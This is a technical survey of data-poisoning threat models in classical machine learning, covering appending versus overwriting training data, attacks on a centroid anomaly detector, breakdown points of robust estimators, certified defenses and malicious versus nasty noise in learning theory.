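# Threat models in data poisoning: adding or replacing training data, and limits on the attacker's share or the attack's length

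## How training data can be attacked, and a simple learner to test it on

Data poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data. A spam filter learns from examples of old mail, and an intrusion detector learns from recorded network traffic. Many of these examples come from strangers, and anyone who supplies some of them has some influence on the model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as control of a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Model poisoning instead changes the model's parameters directly, while evasion disguises an input to get it past a model that is already trained. The oldest poisoning attacks that NIST lists come from computer security. One targeted programs that learn to recognise computer worms (2006), and another targeted spam filters (2008).

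*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two different attacks. The first targets SpamBayes, a mail filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends the victim messages containing a whole dictionary of words. The victim marks them as spam, and the filter trains on them and begins to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. It then blocks so much legitimate mail that the victim may switch it off. The second attack targets a system that detects floods of traffic on a backbone network and that operators retrain on recent traffic. The attacker sends extra traffic along the route he plans to flood later, so that the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. An attacker who could see only his own entry point raised average traffic by 10% during a single training week, which increased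 the share of floods the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

Ordinary learning theory offers little protection here because it assumes that the training data and the test case are independent. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) points out that an attacker who chooses data with a particular test case in mind breaks this assumption. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) also distinguishes poisoning from noise. By its definition, a poisoner has a budget and chooses which examples to attack, whereas under noise, chance decides for each example whether anyone can tamper with it. Security researchers use the term more loosely, and also speak of poisoning when chance decides which points in a stream the attacker controls.

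### Appending and rewriting

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, borrow two terms from file permissions. An attacker with "append" permission can send new data, which the learner may or may not take in, but cannot change the data already stored. An attacker with "write" permission can change the stored data. Their example of append permission is a web server, whose owner can lock down the data on the machine but cannot easily stop outsiders from sending requests. A detector that learns from requests will learn from the outsiders' requests too.

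Current work often assumes the stronger attacker, who can replace training data as well as add to it. In the more general of the two threat models in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), the attacker can replace up to a set number of training samples with arbitrary points and knows all the data and the model at every training step. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) acknowledges that a realistic attacker has no control over the clean data, but follows earlier work on targeted attacks in allowing some of it to be replaced, and notes that this makes the attack easier. A proof that a model withstands an attacker who can replace data is therefore a stronger guarantee than one that covers only added data. However, a successful attack that depended on replacing data is weaker evidence of what an outsider could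 do.

Some attackers fit neither description because they can only alter existing data points. The network detector above, for example, treats each slice of time as one data point. The attacker can add traffic to existing slices, but he can't create a slice or fully control one, since each also contains everybody else's traffic. Huang and colleagues call this an alteration model, in which the attacker changes many points by a limited amount each. They contrast it with an insertion model, in which the attacker fully controls a few points. Their insertion model covers both adding points and replacing existing ones.

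It also matters when the learner trains. If it trains once on a fixed set, the attacker has to insert his data beforehand and can't adjust it afterward. Many systems have to keep training because what they model keeps changing, as network traffic does with the time of day. They retrain periodically or, at the extreme, update after every data point. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observe in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that continuous training lets an attacker shape the model gradually, in a way that may be hard to detect. The danger is greatest where the current model helps select the data for the next one, because a small early success lets in more of the attacker's data later.

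*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies an intermediate case, in which a model learns tasks one after another and the attacker can access the data of only one task and never the model. Most standard defences look for a small poisoned fraction of the whole training set, and according to the paper they are unsuited to this kind of training.

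### The centroid detector

The effect of these distinctions is easier to see with a learner simple enough to follow by hand. Barreno and colleagues chose one because it allowed an exact analysis, and they said it was not the state of the art. According to *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), the problem came out of work on virus and intrusion detection, and Blaine Nelson first analysed it in 2005.

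The learner is an anomaly detector: it builds a picture of normal data and flags whatever falls outside. Each item becomes a point in space. In the experiments of Kloft and Laskov the items were web requests, and the coordinates described which three-byte sequences a request contained. The detector takes the mean of $n$ clean points,

$$c_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j ,$$

and accepts a new point $x$ if its distance from the mean is at most a fixed radius $r$. The acceptance region is an interval in one dimension, a disc in two and a ball in general. Crude as this is, it works. After training on 1,000 clean requests, the detector scored 0.987 at telling real exploits from harmless traffic, on a scale where 1 is perfect and only settings with under 1% false alarms count.

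Much of the later analysis assumes that the starting data are clean and that the radius never changes. Kloft and Laskov defend the fixed radius by arguing that operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and that an attacker could also poison a radius that the detector learned for itself.

After the start, the detector learns from every point it accepts and from no others. If it never forgets anything, the $k$-th accepted point $x_k$ moves the centre from $c_{k-1}$ to

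$$c_k = c_{k-1} + \frac{1}{n+k}\,(x_k - c_{k-1}).$$

Each accepted point has slightly less influence on the centre than the one before. With $n = 100$, the first moves the centre 1/101 of the way towards itself, and the nine-hundredth only 1/1,000 of the way. This makes the detector hard for an attacker to shift, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

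The alternative is a fixed window. The detector holds exactly $n$ points, and each newcomer pushes out an old one, $x_{\text{old}}$:

$$c_k = c_{k-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(x_k - x_{\text{old}}).$$

Now every newcomer has weight $1/n$, however long the detector has been running. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules for choosing what to forget:

- Oldest-out removes the point with the earliest timestamp. Any given point is gone after $n$ further acceptances.
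- Random-out removes a stored point picked at random.
- Nearest-out removes the stored point closest to the newcomer, which ought to keep the remaining set varied.
- Average-out removes an imaginary point sitting exactly at the current mean, so that the update becomes $c_k = c_{k-1} + (x_k - c_{k-1})/n$. Old points fade gradually and never quite vanish.

Average-out is the easiest to analyse and needs the least memory, because the detector only has to store the mean. It also matches random-out on average, since the expected position of a randomly chosen stored point is the mean.

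### The best single attack point

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept one particular point $A$, say a request that carries an exploit, which lies outside the ball. He can append points and has to drag the ball until it covers $A$. Relative displacement measures his progress. Let $a$ be the direction from the original centre to the target, as a vector of length one. Then

$$D_k = \frac{(c_k - c_0)\cdot a}{r}.$$

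$D$ is the distance the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii, ignoring sideways movement. A target that starts three radii from the centre falls inside the ball only once $D$ is at least 2, because the ball extends one radius from its centre. With a smaller ball, the same target is more radii away, so the attacker needs a larger $D$ to reach it, but the operator gets more false alarms.

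In a one-dimensional example, the centre starts at 0, the radius is 1, the target is at 3, and the learner has 100 clean points and unlimited memory. The attacker adds one point $x$ at a time. If the detector accepts the first point, the centre moves to $x/101$. A point at 0.5 moves the centre to about 0.005, and a point at 1 moves it to about 0.0099. The detector rejects a point at 1.1, so the centre doesn't move. The best choice is therefore 1, the edge of the acceptance region on the target's side. The region then runs from about −0.99 to 1.0099, so the attacker puts the next point at 1.0099. The attacker repeats this until the centre reaches 2, when the region includes the target.

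The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Write the attack point as $x_k = c_{k-1} + b$, where $b$ can be no longer than $r$. With unlimited memory the step adds

$$D_k - D_{k-1} = \frac{1}{n+k}\cdot\frac{b\cdot a}{r},$$

which is largest when all of $b$ points at the target, that is, when $x_k = c_{k-1} + ra$. Barreno and colleagues describe the same spot as the place where the line from the mean to the goal crosses the boundary. The gain does not depend on where the centre currently is, so an attacker whose every point triggers an update loses nothing by taking the biggest step each time. In practice he may have to settle for somewhat less, because he must build a real web request and there may be none that lands exactly on the best spot. An analysis that ignores this overestimates him, and for a security bound that is the safe direction in which to err.

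Using a fixed window does not change the attacker's best single step under three of the rules, oldest-out, random-out and average-out. These rules choose which point to discard without regard to where the new point lies, so the attacker still wants his point as far towards the target as the detector allows.

Under nearest-out, the attacker's choice of $x$ also determines which stored point is removed. Suppose the window holds three points, at −0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, with mean 0 and radius 1, and the target is again at 3. A new point at the edge, at 1, replaces the one at 0.8 and moves the centre by only 0.2/3, or about 0.07. A new point at −0.41 replaces the one at −0.9 and moves the centre by 0.49/3, or about 0.16, even though it lies on the far side of the centre from the target. In general, the attacker has to find the best position for replacing each stored point and then compare the results.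 In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the centre kept moving towards the target, and in high dimensions it moved faster than under average-out, although they had thought nearest-out might be harder to attack.

### What a threat model has to state

Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish a security guarantee, because security concerns what might happen and not only what happens on average. A learner that withstands known attacks may still fail against a new one. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, but only if we specify what the attacker may do to the data, how much of it they may supply or change, for how long, and what they know. The centroid detector shows how much a guarantee depends on each of these assumptions.

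How far an attacker can move the detector depends on whether he may append points or overwrite stored ones. With 100 stored points, a radius of 1 and a target at 3, an append attacker's first point moves the centre by less than 0.01. A write attacker can replace a stored point at 0 with the value 200, which moves the mean to 2, so the detector accepts the target after one change. The acceptance test applies only to new points, so it doesn't check the altered one. A bound that relies on that test therefore holds for appending but fails completely for writing, unless the threat model also limits how far an altered point may lie from the others. A detector that stores only its mean has no old points to overwrite, and tampering with the mean itself would be model poisoning as NIST defines it.

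A threat model can cap either the number of points the attacker controls or his share of the data. Capping the number limits how far he can move the centre in total. If his share is capped instead, benign points keep arriving around the old mean and pull the centre back, so his expected progress can level off however long he continues. Operators can also limit the attack by monitoring false alarms, because a ball that has drifted far enough starts to reject honest traffic.

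The length of an attack matters even when the number of points is fixed. If the attacker delivers all the points before a single retraining, they must all fit inside the initial ball, and the centre moves by less than one radius. If the attacker spreads the same points over many retrainings, later points can start from a boundary that has already moved. Once the attack stops, forgetting old points helps the defender. Under oldest-out, $n$ accepted benign points remove all of the attack's effect, whereas with unlimited memory they only dilute it.

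The best attack point is $c_{k-1} + ra$, so the attacker has to know where the centre is. If he places the point too far out, the detector rejects it; if he places it too close in, the centre moves less than it could. Kloft and Laskov assume that he always knows the current centre exactly. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret, and add that anyone who can observe the same traffic can estimate the centre fairly well. Huang and colleagues accept the principle but warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make an analysis too pessimistic. A bound proved against an all-knowing attacker still holds against any attacker who knows less, provided the other limits stay the same. But a bound that assumes the attacker chooses his points in advance may fail against an adaptive attacker, who looks at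 the data or the learner's state before choosing.

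## Adding points and replacing points: definitions and conversion between budgets

The centroid detector tests each new point before learning from it, which limits what an attacker can do by appending points. Many learners have no such test and train once on everything in the data set. For these learners, the difference between appending and overwriting is how many benign points are lost and who chooses them.

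Suppose the benign data set has $n$ points and the attacker has a budget of $m$.

- **Addition:** the attacker inserts $m$ points and every benign point stays. The learner trains on $n+m$ points, and the attacker's share is $m/(n+m)$.
- **Random replacement:** chance picks $m$ of the $n$ benign points, with every group of $m$ equally likely, and the attacker's points take their places. The attacker's share is $m/n$.
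- **Chosen replacement:** the attacker picks which $m$ benign points to lose. His share is again $m/n$.
- **Deletion:** the attacker removes $m$ benign points and inserts nothing. His share is zero, but the remaining $n-m$ points may no longer be a fair sample.

The same $m$ gives a slightly smaller share under addition than under replacement, because the data set grows. To reach a share $\nu$ by addition, the attacker needs $\nu n/(1-\nu)$ points. For example, when $n=100$, the attacker must add about 11 points to make up a tenth of the final data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) builds this correction into its definitions. With a budget $\eta$, an attacker who adds points may insert $\eta n/(1-\eta)$ of them, while attackers who delete or change points are limited to $\eta n$.

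### The mean under each kind of attack

Take 100 benign values, half of them −1 and half +1, so that the mean is 0. The attacker wants to raise the mean, has a budget of 10, and cannot use values above +1.

If the attacker adds ten points at +1, the total rises to 10 and the mean to 10/110, or 0.091. Under random replacement, the ten removed points sum to zero on average, so the mean rises to 10/100, or 0.10, on average. In a single draw, the mean can range from 0, if all ten removed points were at +1, to 0.20, if all ten were at −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Under chosen replacement, the attacker removes ten points at −1. Each swap of a −1 for a +1 raises the total by 2, so the mean reaches 0.20.

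If the attacker only deletes points, removing ten of the −1s leaves 90 values with a mean of 10/90, or about 0.11, which is slightly more than he gains by adding ten points.

The general formulas show where the differences come from. Let $\mu$ be the benign mean, $z$ the value of the attack points and $\mu_R$ the mean of the benign points that disappear. Then the mean moves by

$$\frac{m}{n+m}\,(z-\mu)\ \text{ under addition,}\qquad \frac{m}{n}\,(z-\mu_R)\ \text{ under replacement.}$$

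Under random replacement, $\mu_R$ equals $\mu$ on average, so the two formulas differ only in the attacker's share. That difference explains the gap between 0.091 and 0.10, and adding an eleventh point would nearly close it, giving 0.099. The gap between 0.10 and 0.20 is a real difference in the attacker's power that comes from the choice of $\mu_R$.

Chosen replacement doubles the damage here because the removed points lie as far below the mean as the attack points lie above it. The factor of two does not hold in general. If the attacker could use the value +1,000, the mean would rise by 90.9 under addition, by 100 on average under random replacement and by 100.1 under chosen replacement. Choosing which points to replace matters most when something, such as a filter or a natural range, keeps the attack points close to the benign ones.

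### Why one replacement counts as two changes

A replacement is a deletion followed by an addition. In the example, removing ten −1s raises the mean from 0 to 0.11, and adding ten +1s to the remaining 90 points raises it to 0.20.

Certificates often measure the attack by symmetric distance, the number of points that are in only one of the two data sets. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, describe it as the minimum number of insertions and removals needed to turn one set into the other. Ten additions or ten deletions give a distance of 10, but replacing ten benign points with new ones gives a distance of 20. (Where values repeat, as in the example, each copy counts separately.) A certificate for distance $\tau$ therefore covers $\tau$ additions or $\tau$ deletions, but only $\tau/2$ replacements, rounded down. Wang and Feizi follow common usage in calling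 $\tau$ the maximum number of poisoned samples. A reader who takes a poisoned sample to mean an overwritten record would think the certificate covers twice as many replacements as it does. The same applies to certificates for models that vote.

A guarantee against replacement can also cover addition, provided the sizes match. If an attacker adds $m$ points to $n$ benign ones, the result could also be a benign set of $n+m$ points in which the attacker replaced $m$. So a learner that withstands $m$ chosen replacements in every benign set of size $n+m$ also withstands $m$ additions to $n$ points. The converse fails, because an attacker who can only add points cannot control which benign points the learner sees. With 110 benign values, again half −1 and half +1, ten chosen replacements move the mean by 20/110, or 0.18. That is exactly twice the effect of adding ten points to 100, which gives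 the same final size.

The same effect appears in the median, where the shift is a whole number of ranks. Among 101 distinct benign values in increasing order, the median is the 51st. If the attacker adds ten points above all of them, there are 111 points, and the median moves up 5 ranks to the 56th benign value. If the attacker instead replaces the ten lowest values with ten above all the benign ones, the total stays at 101, but the lowest remaining value is the original 11th, so the median moves up 10 ranks to the original 61st. Deleting the ten lowest values causes 5 ranks of this shift, and adding the ten high values causes the other 5.

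| Attack with a budget of 10 | Shift of the mean (100 values at ±1) | Shift of the median (101 distinct values) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.091 | 5 ranks |
| Random replacement | 0.10 on average | 5.5 ranks on average |
| Chosen replacement | 0.20 | 10 ranks |
| Deletion of low values | 0.11 | 5 ranks |

How much the median's value changes when it shifts by 5 or 10 ranks depends on the spacing of the benign values near it, and the change is small where they are close together.

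### Corrupting a distribution instead of a sample

Statisticians often skip the individual points and describe the corruption of the distribution from which they come. In the model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the benign distribution $P$ becomes the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q ,$$

where the attacker chooses $Q$ freely. Each data point comes from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from $Q$ otherwise. Blanc and colleagues treat this mixture as the counterpart of addition for an attacker who cannot see the sample. The attacker has no way to clear out a particular kind of benign data, since every region keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its original probability. With $P$ split evenly between −1 and +1, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and all of $Q$ at +1, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55, and the mean is 0.10.

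The counterpart of chosen replacement uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The attacker may pick any distribution within distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$. In the example, he can move a probability of 0.1 from −1 to +1. The probabilities become 0.40 and 0.60, and the mean is 0.20, as it was for chosen replacement in the sample. Equivalently, we can draw a benign point and a corrupted point as a pair, in whatever way makes them agree as often as possible. The total variation distance is then the probability that they differ, which is the share of points an attacker would have to replace.

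Any mixture with weight $\varepsilon$ lies within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$, but not every distribution within that distance is such a mixture. Huber's attacker would need a weight of 0.2 to reach the 0.40 and 0.60 of the example. Sometimes no weight below 1 is enough. *Some notes on location and scatter functionals* (2005) gives the example of data that can't be negative, which no mixture containing a normal distribution can match, because the mixture always keeps some of the normal's negative values. But if the benign data are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, only 2.3% of them fall below zero, and an attacker with a total variation budget of 0.023 can remove them all.

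*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) uses the same rule to limit an attacker who changes the sample and one who changes the distribution it is drawn from. Changing a point has cost $1/\eta$, leaving it alone has cost 0, and the average cost per point may not exceed 1. The attacker can therefore change at most a fraction $\eta$ of the sample, or move the distribution by at most $\eta$ in total variation. The rule can also describe an attacker who may alter labels but not inputs, by giving any change to an input infinite cost.

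Samples and distributions match only approximately. A sample of 100 points from a mixture with $\varepsilon=0.1$ contains 10 attack points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, whereas the attacker in the earlier definitions has exactly $m$. Huber's attacker must also choose $Q$ before the sample is drawn. Learning theorists study related versions of the two models, called malicious noise and nasty noise, and one of their main questions is whether seeing the sample first helps the attacker.

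### The breakdown point

In robust statistics, the standard measure of how much corruption an estimate can take is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data with which an attacker can push the estimate beyond every bound. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls introducing the idea for distributions in his 1968 thesis. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the standard versions for finite samples in 1983.

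*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) defines the addition breakdown point as the smallest $m/(n+m)$ for which adding $m$ arbitrary values to $n$ good observations can make the estimate diverge. The replacement breakdown point is the smallest $m/n$ for which replacing $m$ of the $n$ good observations with arbitrary values can make it diverge. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) defines the replacement form with a maximum over all possible groups of replaced points, which makes it chosen replacement, where the attacker picks the points to replace.

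A single bad point can move the mean arbitrarily far. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the mean's breakdown point as $1/(n+1)$ in the addition form, the worst possible value, and *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives $1/n$ in the replacement form. The median breaks down only when the attacker controls about half of the data. With 101 benign values, the attacker has to add 101 points or replace 51. Adding therefore takes about twice as many points as replacing, but the attacker's share of the resulting data is similar, at 1/2 for adding and 51/101 for replacing. No estimator that shifts and rescales along with the data does better than one half. Without that condition, the limit is easy to exceed, since an estimator that always returns 7 never breaks down.

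Authors have tended to analyze whichever form was easier for their estimator. Some prefer addition because they don't have to consider which points to remove. Others prefer replacement, which *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) calls arguably closer to contamination in practice. Zuo (2001), in *Some quantitative relationships between two types of finite sample breakdown point*, derived formulas for converting between the two. Serfling later derived a more general conversion from the fact that a replacement is a deletion plus an addition. Replacing $k$ points can therefore break an estimate exactly when adding $k$ points to some subset of $n-k$ benign points can.

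If the number of points needed depends only on the sample size, both forms approach the same limit $L$ in large samples. With $n$ benign points, the attacker then needs about $Ln$ replacements or $Ln/(1-L)$ additions. For the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of points, $L$ is about 0.29, so the attacker needs about 29 replacements or 41 additions for every 100 benign points.

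For the mean, the breakdown points agree because breakdown concerns attack values $z$ that grow without limit. Next to such values, it makes no difference whether the replaced points were at −1 or +1, so the term $\mu_R$ in the earlier formula becomes negligible. But practical attacks usually stay far from this limit, and the two threat models can then differ considerably even when their breakdown points are equal.

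We can calculate the median for every attacker share $\varepsilon$ of the final data from 0 to 1/2. Suppose the attacker places all of its points above the benign values. Under addition, benign values make up a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, so the median is the $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ quantile of the benign distribution. Under chosen replacement, the attacker also removes the lowest fraction $\varepsilon$ of the benign values, so the median is the $1/2+\varepsilon$ quantile. These quantiles are equal only at $\varepsilon=0$ and $\varepsilon=1/2$. The last two columns of the table give the shift of the median for normally distributed benign data, in standard deviations.

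| Attacker's share | Benign percentile, addition | Benign percentile, chosen replacement | Shift, addition | Shift, chosen replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 66.7 | 75 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 90 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | unlimited | unlimited |

When the attacker's share is small, replacing points does nearly twice as much damage as adding them, but the breakdown point of one half doesn't reflect this difference. Hampel meant the breakdown point to be used with a curve, now known as the bias function, that describes the damage at each level of contamination. The breakdown point is the level at which the curve goes to infinity.

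A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee that small attacks do little harm. In the example with 50 values at −1 and 50 at +1, the usual convention puts the median halfway, at 0. Adding a single point at +1 moves the median to +1, while the mean moves by less than 0.01. According to *Some notes on location and scatter functionals*, any estimator of location, not just the median, that shifts and rescales with the data and reaches a breakdown point of one half must be discontinuous at an even split between two values.

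The addition and replacement breakdown points sometimes differ. Zhang and Li (1998), in *Breakdown properties of location M-estimators*, studied estimators that choose the centre by minimising a total penalty over the data points. They proved that if the penalty has an upper limit, so that very distant points all count the same, the replacement breakdown point approaches a smaller value than the addition breakdown point.

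A crude estimator of this kind shows how that can happen. It places an interval of fixed length where it contains the most points and returns the midpoint. Suppose the best interval contains 60 of 100 benign points and the other 40 are scattered. An attacker who can only add needs 61 points, or 38% of the final data, in a distant cluster to outnumber the 60. An attacker who can choose which points to replace takes them from the main cluster, and after 31 replacements his cluster has 31 points and the main one has 29. With random replacement he would need about 38, since many of the replaced points would be scattered ones.

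Serfling claims that the two limits agree even when the number of points needed depends on the data, which contradicts Zhang and Li. Serfling's proof has a gap. Serfling shows that replacing one particular group of points doesn't break the estimate, then infers that the same is true of every other group of that size. This inference is sound when the number depends only on the sample size, because all groups of the same size are then alike.

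### A certificate for added points only

The choice of threat model also determines what a published guarantee covers. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes that the attacker sees $n$ clean points and adds $\varepsilon n$ of his own, but cannot modify the clean ones. This is append permission in Kloft and Laskov's terms, and the reasoning behind it is much the same. In the 2017 paper, $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of added to clean points, so "30% poisoned data" means 23% of the final training set.

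The learner is a classifier that separates two classes. Before training, the defender throws out points that lie too far from the centroid of their class, either in any direction or along the line that joins the two centroids. Call the set of points that pass this filter $F$, and let $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ be the loss of a model $\theta$ on an input $x$ with label $y$. For any model $\theta$, they compute

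$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The second term is the most that $\varepsilon n$ attack points can add to the loss of a fixed model, which the attacker achieves by placing them all at the point with the highest loss that the filter allows. The defender trains by minimising total loss, so the trained model's loss on the training data is at most $U(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Since no loss is negative, its loss on the clean points is also at most $U(\theta)$. The algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest bound, and the highest-loss points it finds during the search form an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is tight.

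This bound is a guarantee about new data only if the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on test data and the filter discards little of the clean data that matters. Steinhardt and colleagues also note that computing the bound requires the clean data, so it is useful for assessing a defence at the design stage but is not a guarantee for a deployed system.

They first gave the defender the true centroids, which no real defender would know. On MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish), none of the attacks they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with $\varepsilon=0.3$. The certified upper bounds were 7% and 10%. On IMDB reviews, which the classifier labels as positive or negative, their attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with $\varepsilon=0.03$, or 750 reviews added to 25,000 clean ones. They attribute the difference to the nearly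 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which let a wide range of poisoned points pass the filter.

When the defender had to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data, the two image sets were still safe with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.05. At 0.3, however, the attack raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, far above the 7% certified for the defender who knew the true centroids. The attack points pulled the estimated centroid towards them, which tilted the filter until it let them in, much as accepted points pull the ball of the centroid detector.

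None of the certificates carries over to an attacker who replaces clean points. The argument bounds the loss on the clean data by the loss on the training data, which works only if every clean point is still in the training set. If the attacker overwrites all the sarcastic reviews, the model can misclassify sarcasm without increasing the training loss. The test data still contain sarcastic reviews, and $U(\theta)$ does not account for the loss on them. But the IMDB attack should still work under replacement. An attacker who can overwrite 750 reviews could pick them at random and put the same attack points in their place, and removing 3% of the clean data would probably make little difference to the result.

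## What learning theory proves about adding, replacing and seeing the data first

An attacker who picks which benign points to overwrite has two advantages over one who can only add points. He can destroy data, and he has usually looked at the data to decide what to destroy. Either advantage can exist without the other. An attacker might see the whole sample but be unable to remove any of it, or he might remove every sarcastic review by a rule he fixed before anyone collected the reviews.

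An oblivious attacker must choose the corruption before the sample is drawn, although he may know the learning algorithm and the distribution the sample will come from. An adaptive attacker sees the sample first. Learning theorists have asked how much an attacker gains from choosing which data to destroy and from seeing the sample first.

### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Most of this work builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a model Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Examples come independently from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and an unknown target function from a known class labels each one + or −. The learner must produce a rule that, with high probability over the sample, misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples from $\mathcal D$.

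Valiant added an attacker in 1985, in a model now called malicious noise. As Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) define it in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, the attacker gets to replace each example independently with probability $\nu$, and otherwise the learner receives the clean example. The attacker can substitute any input with any label, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. This is random replacement, but because chance alone decides which clean examples are lost, the rest are still a fair sample and the model is essentially one of addition.

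Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, introduced a stronger attacker who uses chosen replacement. He sees the whole sample, then replaces examples of his choice with the same number of arbitrary ones. In the version that Blanc, Huang and colleagues use, the attacker's share of the sample has the same distribution as in malicious noise, but he can make more replacements in the samples where they do the most harm.

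For any class that meets some mild conditions, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee with a deterministic rule is

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\ \text{ under malicious noise,}\qquad 2\nu\ \text{ under nasty noise.}$$

Blanc, Huang and colleagues credit the first limit to Michael Kearns and Ming Li (1993) and the second to Bshouty and colleagues. With a tenth of the data corrupted, the limits are 11.1% and 20%.

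A small example shows where they come from. Suppose two possible targets agree everywhere except on one input, $x^*$, which has probability $q$. One target labels it + and the other −. If the attacker can make $x^*$ appear equally often with each label, the learner can't tell from the data which target is right. Under malicious noise, correctly labelled copies of $x^*$ make up a share $(1-\nu)q$ of the data, and the attacker can add wrongly labelled copies up to a share $\nu$. The labels balance when $q=\nu/(1-\nu)$. Under nasty noise, he only has to relabel half of the copies, a share $q/2$ of the data, so the labels balance when $q=2\nu$. A deterministic rule must choose one label for $x^*$, so it will be wrong with probability $q$ for one of the two targets.

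The limits apply to deterministic rules because a rule that predicts by coin toss on $x^*$ would be wrong only half as often there. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the malicious limit as a noise rate for a given error. No learner can reach error $\varepsilon$, however large the sample, if the noise rate is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, randomized rules can tolerate slightly more noise.

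A simple learner comes close to both limits. It searches the whole class for the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The true target disagrees only with attack points, of which there are about $\nu n$ among $n$ examples, so the chosen rule disagrees with no more than that. Under malicious noise the $(1-\nu)n$ surviving examples are a fair sample, so the rule's error is at most about $\nu n/((1-\nu)n)$. Under nasty noise it may be wrong on $\nu n$ of the survivors and also on the $\nu n$ examples that the attacker removed, or $2\nu n$ of the original $n$. (Both calculations assume that the sample is large and the class simple enough for error on the sample to match error on new data.)

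So if the learner has unlimited computing time, choosing which points to replace gains the attacker about a factor of two, as it did with the mean of values at ±1. But searching the whole class usually takes far too long. In the conference version of their paper, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) acknowledged that their general algorithm might be inefficient, and showed that a fairly wide family of classes has efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The two kinds of noise differ more when the learner has to be efficient.

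### Hiding the sample from the attacker

Nasty noise gives the attacker both advantages. Blanc, Lange and colleagues isolated the value of seeing the sample by fixing the type of corruption and comparing an adaptive attacker with an oblivious one.

Some algorithms are easier to attack for someone who has seen the data. For example, suppose an algorithm receives many tosses of a fair coin and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker can hardly move the chance of acceptance from 1%, because the number of heads varies too much. An adaptive attacker who may add 99 tosses can count the heads and add enough to reach a multiple of 100, so the algorithm always accepts. The useful question is therefore whether some modified algorithm can do as well against the adaptive attacker as the original does against the oblivious one.

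One large group of algorithms needs no modification. A statistical-query algorithm accesses the data only by querying the average of some function over it. Each answer is correct to within a set tolerance, and the next query may depend on it. Such an algorithm cannot count heads modulo 100. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that seeing the sample gives the attacker essentially no advantage against these algorithms, for every standard type of corruption.

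For all other algorithms they proposed subsampling. If the original algorithm uses $n$ examples, the procedure is:

1. Collect $N$ examples, where $N$ is much larger than $n$.
2. Let the attacker see all $N$ and corrupt his share of them.
3. Pick $n$ of the $N$ at random, without replacement.
4. Run the original algorithm on those $n$.

The attacker knows the data but not which part of it the algorithm will use. In the coin example, he can still raise the proportion of heads, but he no longer controls the remainder after division by 100.

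They proved that subsampling works when the attacker can only add points. For any fixed set of added points, the probability that the benign sample makes this set more effective than the best oblivious attack falls exponentially as $N$ grows. But the attacker picks the set after seeing the sample, so the proof has to cover every set he might pick, and the number of these sets also grows exponentially. A small subsample rarely contains the same added point twice, so the attacker loses little by using only about $n^2/\varepsilon$ different points, each copied many times. There are far fewer such sets, and for large enough $N$ the chance that any of them beats the best oblivious attack is small.

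A 2021 attack by Deng and colleagues illustrates this result in practice. It targets the lasso, a standard method for choosing which variables matter in a regression. The lasso often chooses the wrong variables when the attacker sees the data before adding points, but it succeeds against an oblivious attacker. By the theorem, subsampling first would make the lasso succeed against both.

The argument fails for deletion and replacement. It works for addition because an attacker who adds points has the same options whatever the sample contains, but whether an attacker should delete a point depends on what that point is.

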